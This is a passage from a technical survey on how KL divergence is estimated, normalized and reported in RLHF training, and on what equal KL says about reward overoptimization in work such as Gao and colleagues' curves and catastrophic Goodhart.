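The choice of estimator can also change the policy that training produces. Training adjusts a model's weights by following a gradient, and an estimator with the right average value can have the wrong gradient. Tang and Munos show that the plain estimator, used as a training loss, has a gradient that averages zero, so it doesn't restrain the policy. Schulman's version gives the gradient of the KL with the two models swapped. Half the squared log-ratio has the wrong value but the right gradient, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also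 shows.

Shah and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. With the plain estimate, training was stable when they subtracted it from the reward and unstable when they put it in the loss. With Schulman's estimator, training collapsed when they subtracted it from the reward and was stable when they put it in the loss. Two papers can therefore report a "KL penalty" with the same β even though the penalty restrains their policies in different ways.

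Amini and colleagues also trained 18 models with gradients from the plain estimator and 18 with gradients from the Rao–Blackwellized one, and plotted reward against KL. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% were trained with the Rao–Blackwellized estimator. When they repeated training five times with each estimator, reward and KL varied much more across the runs that used the plain one.

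### Which differences could be noise

The GPT-2 experiment indicates roughly how large sampling noise is. A standard deviation of 0.16 nats would be implausibly small for one response, so it presumably describes the average over all 512 prompts. That implies a standard deviation of about 3.6 nats for a single response. If two policies have a similar spread and researchers estimate each K from 64 responses with the plain estimator, a difference of up to about 1.3 nats could easily be noise. With 1,000 responses each, that limit falls to about 0.3 nats. Detecting a gap of 0.5 nats between two training methods takes about 420 responses from each.

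By this standard, ordinary sampling noise can't explain the differences between the 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats that Stiennon and colleagues reported for three values of β. The gap between their policies at 14 and 18 nats is probably real too, though log-ratios may vary more at a higher K. Differences of less than a nat between neighboring points on a reward plot are much less certain, especially if each method was trained only once. Best-of-n values from the formula have no sampling noise. Long reasoning responses probably have a wider spread than short film reviews and would need larger samples.

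Published error bars don't account for rare events that the sample missed. Finding no derailed response among 64 is compatible with a true rate of more than 4%. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator helps only partly. If the policy opens 1% of its responses with a token that the reference model gives a one-in-a-million probability, this estimator counts the 0.08 nats for that choice in every sample, but it misses any KL that follows the token unless the sample includes such a response.

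Collecting more samples doesn't correct errors caused by top-k sampling, a forbidden end-of-sequence token or a minimum probability. If one study reports 18.4 nats and another 27.6 because their programs use different minimum probabilities, larger samples will make both estimates more precise but won't close the gap.

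## Per response, per token or per byte: what each normalization keeps and loses

Two research groups can estimate the same policy's KL correctly and still publish values that differ by a factor of several hundred, because one reports the total for a whole response and the other divides that total by the number of tokens, yet both label the result "KL".

### Six ways to report one measurement

Suppose researchers sample a set of responses from the policy. Response i has Lᵢ tokens and Bᵢ bytes, and its token log-ratios sum to kᵢ nats. All six schemes below start from these numbers. In the last row, C is a ceiling, the K of a policy that has changed as much as the reference model allows.

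| Scheme | Formula | Stays the same when | Distorts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence KL (K) | mean of kᵢ | responses gain text on which both models agree | makes a uniform change look larger in longer responses | How strongly does one response reveal which model wrote it? |
| Per-token KL, pooled | Σkᵢ / ΣLᵢ | a uniform change covers more tokens | dilutes one-off changes; depends on the tokenizer | How much do the models' predictions differ at an average token? |
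| Per-token KL, per response | mean of kᵢ / Lᵢ | a uniform change covers more tokens | gives tokens in short responses extra weight; depends on the tokenizer | How high is the rate of change in an average response? |
| Per-byte KL | Σkᵢ / ΣBᵢ | a uniform change covers more text, or the tokenizer cuts it differently | dilutes one-off changes; varies between scripts | How much longer does each byte's code become under the reference model? |
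| √K | √(mean of kᵢ) | K stays the same | shrinks large differences; doesn't add up over tokens | How far has the policy moved, if KL behaves like a squared length? |
| Share of a ceiling | K / C | the reference model has more or fewer possible answers | depends on the choice of C | How much of the possible change has training used up? |

Dividing KL by the number of bytes solves the tokenizer problem, but it makes the value depend on the writing system. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Hindi letter takes three, so the same KL per letter gives a per-byte value one third as large in Hindi.

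### Two averages that share a name

Suppose one response has 10 tokens and a summed log-ratio of 5 nats, and another has 1,000 tokens and 10 nats. Pooling all the tokens gives an average of 15/1,010, or 0.015 nats per token. Averaging within each response first gives the mean of 5/10 and 10/1,000, or 0.255 nats per token. The second figure is about 17 times the first, and a paper could describe either as "mean KL per token".

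If one response is 100 times as long as another, pooling their tokens gives every token the same weight, so the long response dominates. Averaging response by response makes a token in the short response count 100 times as much as a token in the long one. The two methods agree when KL per token doesn't vary with length. If each response contributes a fixed amount of KL plus a constant amount per token, averaging by response gives a higher value, because short responses spread the fixed amount over fewer tokens.

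Only the pooled average converts back to K, the sequence KL. Multiplying 0.015 by the mean length of 505 tokens gives the correct value of about 7.5 nats, whereas multiplying 0.255 by the same length gives 129 nats.

Dividing by each response's own length also causes a less obvious problem, because the policy partly controls that length. Suppose the first token decides between an answer of 10 tokens and one of 100, and the two models agree on everything after it. The reference model chooses each answer half the time, while the policy chooses the short one 40% of the time. With unlimited samples, the three estimators from the previous section give these values:

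| Estimator | Sequence KL | Pooled average | Per-response average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log-ratio | 0.0201 | 0.0003 | −0.0078 |
| Schulman | 0.0201 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| Exact KL at each token | 0.0201 | 0.0003 | 0.0009 |

The estimators give the same total on average because their errors cancel. Dividing by length breaks the cancellation because it shrinks the short answer's negative log-ratio by a factor of 10 and the long answer's positive one by a factor of 100. A penalty on the per-response average of plain log-ratios would therefore reward this policy for drifting towards long answers. A paper that uses this average also has to name its estimator, because more samples won't bring the three values together.

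### The case for dividing

If a policy makes the same small change at every token, K mostly measures how long its responses are. Dividing K by the response length L removes that effect. The choice also matters in training. Because the total is L times the per-token mean, a summed penalty with coefficient β, such as the one Stiennon and colleagues used, acts like a penalty on the per-token mean with coefficient β × L.

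The table compares a summed penalty with an averaged one. We set the coefficient on the averaged penalty to 2.5 so that the two match at 50 tokens. The 0.68 nats figure is the earlier estimate for Olmo's favored opening.

| Change in the policy | Response length | Cost, summed (β = 0.05) | Cost, averaged (coefficient 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats at every token | 50 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 nats at every token | 10,000 | 5 | 0.025 |
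| 0.68 nats in the opening | 50 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 0.68 nats in the opening | 10,000 | 0.034 | 0.00017 |

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the summed penalty rules out the uniform change in long responses, even though the same slight shift in style incurs almost no penalty in short ones. A developer who moves from summaries to long reasoning without changing β makes the penalty for this kind of change 200 times larger. Averaging the penalty avoids this but leaves almost no penalty for the new opening.

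Training on preference pairs raises a similar issue. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter mathematics model with DPO, but replaced the summed log-ratio with its mean over the response's tokens and set β to 5. They argue that with sums, the gap between two responses grows with the number of tokens, so when the responses differ in length, the gap partly reflects length instead of quality. For a 5,000-token response, a coefficient of 5 on the mean is equivalent to 0.001 on the sum.

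The model's responses probably grew longer despite the averaging. With a limit of about 64,000 tokens, its score on BeyondAIME, a set of competition problems, fell from 57.2% to 52.3% after DPO. With a limit of about 128,000 tokens, it rose from 59.4% to 66.0%. The most likely explanation is that the tuned model wrote longer solutions and the lower limit cut many of them off, although the two evaluations also differed in how many requests ran at once. Averaging removes the advantage that comes from adding up more terms, but a policy can still learn to write longer responses if the preferred examples are long.

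### What division hides

Dividing KL by the number of tokens makes a few decisive changes look tiny. Olmo's favored opening greatly improved its accuracy, but averaged over a long response, it adds only about 0.0001 nats per token. From that figure alone, a reader would reasonably conclude that training had done almost nothing.

Per-token KL can also fall while the policy moves further from the reference model. Suppose a policy writes 100-token answers with a K of 5 nats, or 0.05 per token. It then learns to always add 900 tokens of padding at a point where the reference model would stop 90% of the time. If the reference model did continue, it would write the same padding, so the change adds only log 10, or 2.3 nats, for continuing. K rises to 7.3 nats, but per-token KL drops by 85%, to 0.0073, so a penalty on the per-token average would get smaller. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026)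 trains with such a penalty and also uses a separate length penalty to discourage runaway outputs, though the paper doesn't link the two.

The most serious loss is the guarantee that Pinsker's inequality gives for any event A:

|π(A) − π_ref(A)| ≤ √(K/2)

An event here is any property a response either has or lacks, such as containing an insult or reaching the right answer. When K is averaged over prompts, the inequality limits the average difference in an event's probability. A K of 0.02 nats means that no property can become more or less common by more than 10 percentage points, including properties nobody has thought to test. At 2 nats the limit reaches 100 points, so it no longer rules out any change.

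A weaker guarantee still holds at higher values of K, because the two-outcome bound from the section on rare tokens also applies to whole responses. If the reference model does something in one response in a million, a policy with a K of 5.9 nats can do it in at most about 48% of its responses.

A per-token figure supports neither guarantee unless the length comes with it. Consider 0.001 nats per token:

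- Over 20 tokens, K is 0.02 nats, so no property of the response can shift by more than 10 points.
- Over 10,000 tokens, K is 10 nats. That is enough for the policy to include in every response a statement that the reference model makes in one response out of 22,000.

A KL of 0.001 nats limits the average shift in next-token probabilities to about 2 percentage points. That limit may be enough for studying next-token predictions, but safety questions usually concern whole responses. The diversity bound of Skobelev and colleagues applies at either level, as long as the KL and the diversity score describe the same outputs. They tested the bound on next-token predictions in an experiment with synthetic languages, and it held in every context they evaluated.

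### Best-of-1,000 on short and long answers

Best-of-n is a good test because the same procedure can run on answers of any length. For the table, we assume that answers almost never repeat, that a token averages 4 bytes, and that the reference model has an entropy of 1 nat per token. All answers in a column have the same length, so the two per-token averages are equal.

| Scheme | 10-token answers | 10,000-token answers |
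|---|---|---|
| Sequence KL | 5.9 nats | 5.9 nats |
| Per-token KL | 0.59 nats | 0.0006 nats |
| Per-byte KL | 0.15 nats | 0.00015 nats |
| √K | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| K as a share of the reference entropy | 59% | 0.06% |

K is the right measure of how selective the procedure was, and the per-token figure is wrong by a factor of 1,000, because in both columns the procedure drew a thousand answers and kept one. But the per-token figure is the informative one for an observer who sees only ten tokens from the middle of a long answer, along with the text before them. If the KL is spread evenly, those ten tokens provide about 0.006 nats of evidence that best-of-1,000 selected the answer, whereas a complete short answer provides 5.9.

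The result reverses when the change is uniform, with per-token KL the same in both columns while K grows a thousandfold. No single quotient describes both cases, so it would be better to report the fixed amount a and the rate b from K ≈ a + b·L.

The square root has the same strengths and weaknesses as K, in a milder form. If a change is uniform across tokens, lengthening the response from 50 tokens to 10,000 multiplies K by 200 and √K by 14. Unlike K, √K doesn't add across parts of a response. If one part contributes 9 nats and another 16, their square roots are 3 and 4, but the square root of the 25-nat total is 5. The result also depends on whether the average is taken before or after the square root. If one prompt in a hundred has a KL of 300 nats and the rest have none, the square root of the average KL is 1.7, while the average of the square roots is 0.17.

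Expressing K as a share of a ceiling fixes the comparison between the yes/no question and the essay from the section on entropy, since a policy that always gives the same answer scores 100% on both. The difficulty is choosing the ceiling. Suppose the reference model says "yes" 90% of the time:

| Ceiling | Policy that always says "yes" | Policy that always says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the least likely answer | 5% | 100% |
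| Surprisal of the answer the policy gives | 100% | 100% |
| Entropy of the reference model | 32% | 708% |

The 708% is possible because K can exceed the entropy, which is a typical scale for K rather than its maximum. For essays, the surprisal of the least likely answer is so large that dividing K by it would give every realistic policy a score close to zero. Dividing by the surprisal of the policy's own answer works well for the few policies that have settled on one response.

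### Summed and averaged penalties in practice

A training loss can divide by length without containing an averaged penalty. Many reasoning models train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's mean. The original loss, as given in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, sums a reward term and a KL penalty over each response's tokens and divides the total by the response's length.

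Within a response, β weighs the reward against the summed KL even when the loss is averaged over tokens, because the reward term also applies to every token and the division shrinks both terms equally. An example configuration for reasoning models in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets β to 0.001 and allows responses of up to 32,768 tokens. For a 10,000-token response at 0.01 nats per token, the summed KL is 100 nats and the penalty is 0.001 × 100, or 0.1. Multiplying β by the per-token figure would give 0.00001 and make the penalty look negligible.

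Published formulas don't establish a standard normalization. Shah and colleagues write the GRPO objective with the KL term outside the average over tokens, while Hugging Face puts it inside. Shah and colleagues sum the KL penalty over the response when they subtract it from the reward.

The division does change the balance between responses, since each token of a long response counts for less. Later variants change the divisor. DAPO pools all tokens, because its developers found that the original rule penalized poor long responses too little. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, usually the maximum length. If the token KLs of the two responses at the start add up to 5 and 10 nats and the maximum is 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.255 nats under the original rule, 0.015 under DAPO and 0.0075 under Dr. GRPO. Only the constant divisor keeps the penalty proportional to K whatever the lengths. Prignano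 and colleagues pool tokens in their RL stage and accept that this also brings a length bias.

Some developers set a target for the KL instead of a fixed β. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* traces the idea to an early variant of PPO, which doubled or halved β to keep the KL near a target. The first paper that applied RL from human feedback to language models changed β by at most 2% per step, raising it when the KL was above the target and lowering it when the KL was below, so that runs with different random seeds ended with the same KL budget. The training library verl still offers an adaptive controller with a target. If the target is a per-token mean of 0.02 nats, it permits a total KL of 1 nat for a 50-token response and 200 nats for a 10,000-token one, so a policy can increase its total budget by writing longer responses.

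### What training programs log

Hugging Face's GRPO program logs no KL by default, because it sets β to zero and records the KL only when β isn't zero. When it does record the KL, the code in *grpo_trainer.py* applies Schulman's estimator to each token. On each device, it adds up the results and divides by the number of tokens, and then it averages over devices. The logged value is therefore an average per token, although the documentation describes it as the average KL "calculated over generated completions", which sounds like K.

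The logged figure can therefore depend on the hardware. The program logs 0.015 if the two responses in our example share a device and 0.255 if each has its own. It also logs 0.255 if a single device processes the responses one after the other, because the program averages the results of the separate passes. With the original GRPO loss, the program can also average the KL differently for the log and the penalty in the same run, giving 0.015 in the log and 0.255 in the loss.

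Other tools leave the choice open or make a different one:

- PyTorch provides a function that returns a value for each token and lets the user decide how to combine them.
- Swift, another training library, describes its figure as the average KL "on completions", which fits both a total and a per-token mean.
- Twinkle-Kit logs an estimate of KL(old ‖ new), the opposite order to the usual one. It also logs the largest KL at any single token, which would help to reveal a change that the average dilutes. Its sample output has 0.003 for the average and 0.15 for the largest.
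- Lambert gives sample code that sums the log-ratios over each response, which estimates K.

Older advice can mislead users of newer programs. The range of 0 to 10 that Hugging Face's guide recommends almost certainly refers to per-response totals, because at 10 nats per token, the average token would be about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. In a forum thread called *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, one user's GRPO run logs values that rise from about 0.0004 to 0.0006. Judged by the guide's range, that policy has hardly moved, but if the values are pooled per-token averages, 0.0006 corresponds to a K of 0.3 nats for 500-token responses and 6 nats for 10,000-token responses.

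### What recent papers report

Papers from 2025 and 2026 use nearly all of these conventions. Amini and colleagues report totals per response. The 0.005 nats in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* is most likely a per-token mean, and *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* gives figures per byte. *Distill Where the Student Goes* divides each response's KL by its length, including the ending token, and then averages over responses. Its figure wouldn't be comparable with the others even after the right conversion for length, because it measures KL to a larger teacher model, not to the model training started from. A low value there means that the small model has come to resemble its teacher.

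A growing number of papers have no KL figure to report. According to Lambert, the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and the Kimi models drop the KL penalty, and Kimi's use no reference model. In a recipe for terminal agents that he worked on, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version leaves it out. A run without the penalty can still measure KL. Lambert shows an OLMo-2 run with β at zero that logged its KL from the reference model. This requires an extra pass through the reference model for every response.

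Some of these recipes instead limit how far the policy drifts from the slightly older version of itself that generated the responses. Prignano and colleagues compare the probabilities the two versions give each sampled token, and ignore a token's update if the difference is too large and the update would widen it. This limit applies to each token separately and resets with each new batch of responses, so it does not bound K from the starting model.

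## Whether equal KL means equal optimization

Suppose two research groups tune the same reference model, get responses of the same length, estimate K in the same way, and both report 10 nats. None of the problems described so far applies, but one policy may still have gained far more reward than the other. This is because K measures how much the distribution of responses has changed, whether or not the change affects the reward.

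### The original experiment

The best-known evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, whose overoptimization curves made the KL axis standard. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on human demonstrations of instruction following and used the resulting models as both starting policies and references. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. The proxy reward models had 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the gold reward model had 6 billion. The RL runs used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-n went up to n = 60,000.

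They shifted every reward scale so that the starting policy scored zero on average, then fitted the gold reward R as a function of d = √K:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

RL: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how quickly overoptimization cancels the gains. This β is unrelated to the weight of a KL penalty. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β under both methods. In the RL runs, one value of α worked for all proxy sizes.

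Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The RL formula is less certain. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for very light optimization, but the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

The two formulas also imply different declines after the peak. With best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, which is four times the KL at the peak. With RL, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL at the peak. When the KL is twice its value at each method's peak, best-of-n has lost 17% of its highest gain and RL has lost 8%.

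These curves show averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 picked "A sponge". From n = 100 to n = 1,000, best-of-n picked a sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge answer (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48).

### Why RL spends more KL

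RL needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to overoptimize. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimized. They note that a policy can change in ways that add KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward, while a very small but well-targeted change can substantially alter its behavior.

An identity makes this reason precise. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use it in a proof. By the chain rule, K splits into two parts:

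K = KL between the two models' distributions of reward + average KL between their choices among responses with the same reward

Only the first part can change the average reward. The second part is zero for best-of-n, because the procedure selects responses only by score and so preserves the reference model's relative probabilities among responses with the same score.

An RL policy has no such restriction. Suppose it learns to end every answer with "Hope this helps!", which the reference model does 5% of the time, and the phrase doesn't affect the reward. This habit adds 3.0 nats. If the policy's K is 4 nats in total, only 1 nat is left for changes that affect the reward. By contrast, Olmo's favored opening greatly improved accuracy while adding only about 0.7 nats.

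Best-of-n and RL also accumulate KL differently. Best-of-n always samples from the reference model, and its KL grows roughly with log n. RL changes the policy at every step, and Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. Each RL update relies on a limited number of sampled responses, so part of it is probably noise that moves the policy in directions unrelated to the reward.

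Even with one method, equal KL needn't mean equal quality. Gao and colleagues used their RL formula to predict what would happen if developers collected fresh labels and trained a new reward model several times during a run. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the values of d add up. After k equal rounds, the predicted gold reward is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The formula predicts that, at the same final KL, four rounds would beat one by β·d·log 4. The paper didn't test this prediction, and it can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because the formula fails at small d.

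### Where KL worked as a common scale

KL was a better measure of optimization when the method stayed the same. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, both optimized against a proxy with 12 million parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but the gold rewards of both policies peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same for both. A second comparison, with a 3-billion-parameter proxy, gave similar results.

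They also varied the weight of the KL penalty in RL, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL, the policy's gold reward was the same whatever the penalty. A heavier penalty made the run settle at a lower KL, much like stopping training early. They caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

Both findings support using KL to compare similar runs. The policies came from the same model family, had learned from the same demonstrations, answered the same kind of prompts, and were trained with PPO under largely the same settings. Within each comparison, they were also optimized against the same proxy. Under those conditions, the share of KL that has no effect on the reward may well be similar from run to run, so it would hardly affect the comparison. Two policy sizes are also too few to establish a trend.

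Since β falls as the proxy reward model gets larger, the gold reward peaks at a higher KL with a large proxy than with a small one. At 10 nats, the gold reward could therefore still be rising for a policy trained against one proxy and already be falling for one trained against another.

### How much reward a nat can buy

Sequence KL limits the reward gain. If the rewards of the reference model's responses to a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy with a sequence KL of K can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2K).

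To see why, take any positive number t and build a comparison policy π_t. It gives each response its reference probability multiplied by exp(t × (reward − μ)), divided by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to one. The KL from any policy π to π_t can't be negative. Written out, it is

KL(π ‖ π_t) = K − t × gain + log Z ≥ 0

where the gain is the policy's average reward minus μ. For a normal distribution, log Z is t²σ²/2. Rearranging gives

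gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, so we can choose the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, t = √(2K)/σ. The result is σ√(2K).

The comparison policy π_t reaches this ceiling exactly, and it is also the ideal result of RL with a KL penalty of weight 1/t. Best-of-n comes close. If rewards are normal, best-of-10 gains 1.54σ on average, while the ceiling at its KL of 1.4 nats is 1.67σ. Best-of-1,000 gains 3.24σ, while the ceiling at its KL of 5.9 nats is 3.44σ.

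The ceiling is proportional to σ, so a nat of KL allows a larger gain in reward when the reference model's responses vary more in quality. Rewards in the table are in points on a fixed scale.

| σ (points) | Largest gain at 2 nats | Largest gain at 8 nats | Nats needed to gain 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

With any method, the same two-point improvement takes at least 8 nats in the first row and at least 0.5 in the last. Such differences could easily arise between tasks, since the answers to a simple factual question may all be about equally good, while stories range from dull to excellent. Two reference models could also differ in this way on the same task.

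σ includes only the variation in reward among responses to the same prompt, because a policy doesn't affect which prompts it receives. Dividing each gain by σ makes the ceiling √(2K) in every case. Equal KL therefore means the same ceiling on the normalized gain, though the actual gains may differ.

Mroueh proves the same bound for any reward whose tails under the reference model are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Here σ describes the width of the tails and can be larger than the standard deviation. The bound holds for every policy, so no training algorithm can exceed it. For somewhat heavier tails, the bound has an extra term proportional to K. If σ is 1 and that term is 0.5 × K, the bound at 8 nats rises from 4 to 8. For rewards between 0 and a maximum R_max, Aminian and colleagues use the bound R_max × √(K/2), which is the bound for normal tails with σ equal to R_max/2.

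These ceilings apply to whichever reward σ describes, but optimizing a proxy usually raises the gold reward by less. Gao and colleagues work out a simple case where the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise are both normally distributed. The fraction of any proxy gain that comes from the gold reward then equals the gold reward's fraction of the proxy's variance. If the noise and the gold reward have equal variance, half of the proxy gain is a gain in gold reward. At 8 nats, optimizing this proxy can raise the gold reward by at most 2.8 of the gold reward's standard deviations, compared with 4 for optimizing the gold reward directly.

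In this model the gold reward never falls, so independent noise can't explain the declines that Gao and colleagues observed. They attribute most of the decline to the proxy's errors on responses unlike those it was trained on. For instance, a proxy may have learned to score longer answers higher, and continue to do so after extra length has stopped helping.

### A limit set by the preference data

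A reward model can only guide a policy towards good responses if its training data contain enough information to recognize them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, combine this limit with the limit from KL. Their model has a large pool of possible responses with independent, normally distributed gold rewards. Each response is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. The policy doesn't see the rewards, only the results of M comparisons between pairs of responses. They prove that

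gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second limit comes from the number of responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so picking one of the others gives an average reward of μ. At best, the policy picks the highest of about 2pM normal variables, and the expected maximum grows only with the square root of the logarithm of 2pM.

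Suppose p is 0.01 and two policies both have a K of 15 nats.

| Comparisons (M) | log(1 + 2pM) | Largest gain at 15 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.5σ |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.5σ |
| Unlimited | No limit | 5.5σ |

With a thousand comparisons, a policy can't benefit from more than about 3 nats. Ten times as much data raises this limit by at most 2.3 nats. Aouad and colleagues use p as a simple stand-in for how well preferences on one prompt carry over to another. Its value is invented and would be hard to measure for a real dataset.

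They conclude that the KL budget should grow roughly with log(pM), because a larger one risks overoptimization. The theorem supports only the weaker conclusion that the gain is capped. It doesn't show that increasing KL lowers the gold reward. The proxy in their proof is the best possible estimate given the data, and optimizing such a proxy more strongly doesn't make a policy worse on average.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model for the gold scores and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192 (a KL of about 8 nats), and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached.

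For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. When the labels contained realistic noise, log M did slightly better than √(log M). For the two larger proxies, with noise-free labels, √(log M) predicted significantly better than log M. The experiments therefore show convincingly that returns to more data diminish, but the evidence for the exact formula is weaker.

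Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may have come from a wider range of topics rather than from more comparisons. They also didn't train any policies with RL, but approximated its ideal result by reweighting a fixed set of sampled responses. This avoids the changes unrelated to reward that made RL's KL so high in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

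The gold rewards weren't exactly normally distributed either. In four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, low scores extended further from the average than high ones. This would tend to make large gains harder than the normal model suggests.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

The ceiling disappears if very high rewards are common enough. A reward is *heavy-tailed* if its probability of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average reward at a KL as close to zero as we like. They state the result for the average KL per token, but their proof also covers the KL over whole responses.

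The construction takes a high threshold t and raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. Responses with rewards above t then add at least c to the average reward. As t grows, the policy produces these responses less often. They also become rarer under the reference model, which increases their log-ratio, but with a heavy tail the log-ratio grows more slowly than t. The total KL therefore falls towards zero.

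For example, suppose the reference model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for any t above 1, and let c be 10. The last column gives the ceiling for a normal reward with the same standard deviation, 0.87.

| Threshold t | Share of policy's responses above t | K (nats) | Reward gain | Ceiling for a normal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 15 | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 15 | 0.06 |
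| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 15 | 0.007 |

In the last row, the policy differs from the reference model in one response in a million, but its average reward is 11 times as high.

This is harmful when the proxy's errors have a heavy tail and true quality has a light one, because true quality then can't rise much at a KL near zero. The proxy reward can still grow without limit at that small KL, while the responses remain no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

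The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. In the second row of the table, the reference model produces a suitable response once in 10¹⁵ draws, and RL can't reinforce a response that it never samples. A real model with limited response length also has a finite number of possible responses, so its rewards are heavy-tailed only over some range.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were approximately normal, and scores for random strings of tokens were mostly similar, though one of the tests was ambiguous. They also searched automatically for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The highest-scoring sequence had a reward of 2.24, but its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340.

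A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise copied the Llama model would have a KL of 13.35 nats, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. A policy that sampled only from the highest-scoring 1 in 630,000 of the model's ordinary responses would have the same KL, but its average reward would rise far more. The two policies have the same reference model, reward model and KL, but only the second has optimized the reward to a useful degree.

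Light-tailed errors in the proxy don't guarantee that optimization will improve true quality. Kwa and colleagues show that stronger optimization keeps improving quality if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. This can fail if the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, the proxy is accurate for very good and very bad responses but makes large errors on mediocre ones. The very highest proxy scores then go mostly to mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting for them brings no lasting improvement.

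They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall even though public reward models appear to have light tails. They also think it possible that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search would find heavy tails in the public models.

### Proxy reward as the horizontal axis

Both methods try to raise the proxy reward, so it could replace KL on the horizontal axis. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, RL and best-of-n looked much more alike than they did on the KL axis. RL still needed a higher proxy reward than best-of-n at first to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward later peaked at a higher value.

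Measuring optimization by reward leaves out changes that don't affect the reward, such as a habit of ending every answer with the same phrase. Its main weakness is that different reward models have no common unit, and two unrelated ones may not even rank responses in the same order. Gao and colleagues could put their proxies on one scale by calibrating them against the gold model's labels. Researchers who rely on human preferences would need held-out human judgments to do the same.

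The σ√(2K) bound suggests a partial solution. It implies that raising the proxy reward by Δ requires at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats, where σ is now the spread of the proxy's scores under the reference model. If an RL policy at 10 nats has raised its proxy reward by 2σ, the most efficient policy could have done the same with 2 nats, and the other 8 indicate how inefficiently the run used its KL. The conversion assumes roughly normal scores and could be badly wrong for a heavy-tailed proxy.

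KL was a better axis than proxy reward for comparing the PPO runs with different KL penalties. A heavier penalty produced a higher proxy reward at the same KL but left the gold reward unchanged. The gold curves from these runs therefore coincide when plotted against KL but separate when plotted against proxy reward, which makes the penalized runs appear to have optimized more for the same quality. Proxy reward was still the better axis for comparing PPO with best-of-n.

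Neither KL nor the proxy's score measures how reliable the proxy is. Aminian and colleagues ran best-of-n on a one-billion-parameter model with a strong and a weak reward model, and another language model judged the selected responses. Quality fell at large n with the weak reward model but not the strong one. The best-of-n formula gives the same KL for both at a given n. The weak model's own scores can't show the decline either, because the highest of n scores never falls as n grows.

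## Whether published overoptimization curves fit on one axis

After Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against KL, other groups drew similar plots for other models, tasks and training methods. Most of these curves also rise and then fall. If they could share one horizontal axis, a developer could read from it roughly how many nats a policy can spend before its answers start to get worse. For that to work, five things would have to be true:

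1. The studies measure the same KL, in the same direction and with estimators that agree.
2. They report it in the same units, such as nats per response.
3. Their reference models are similar enough that a nat allows a similar change in behavior.
4. Their training methods get a similar amount of reward out of each nat.
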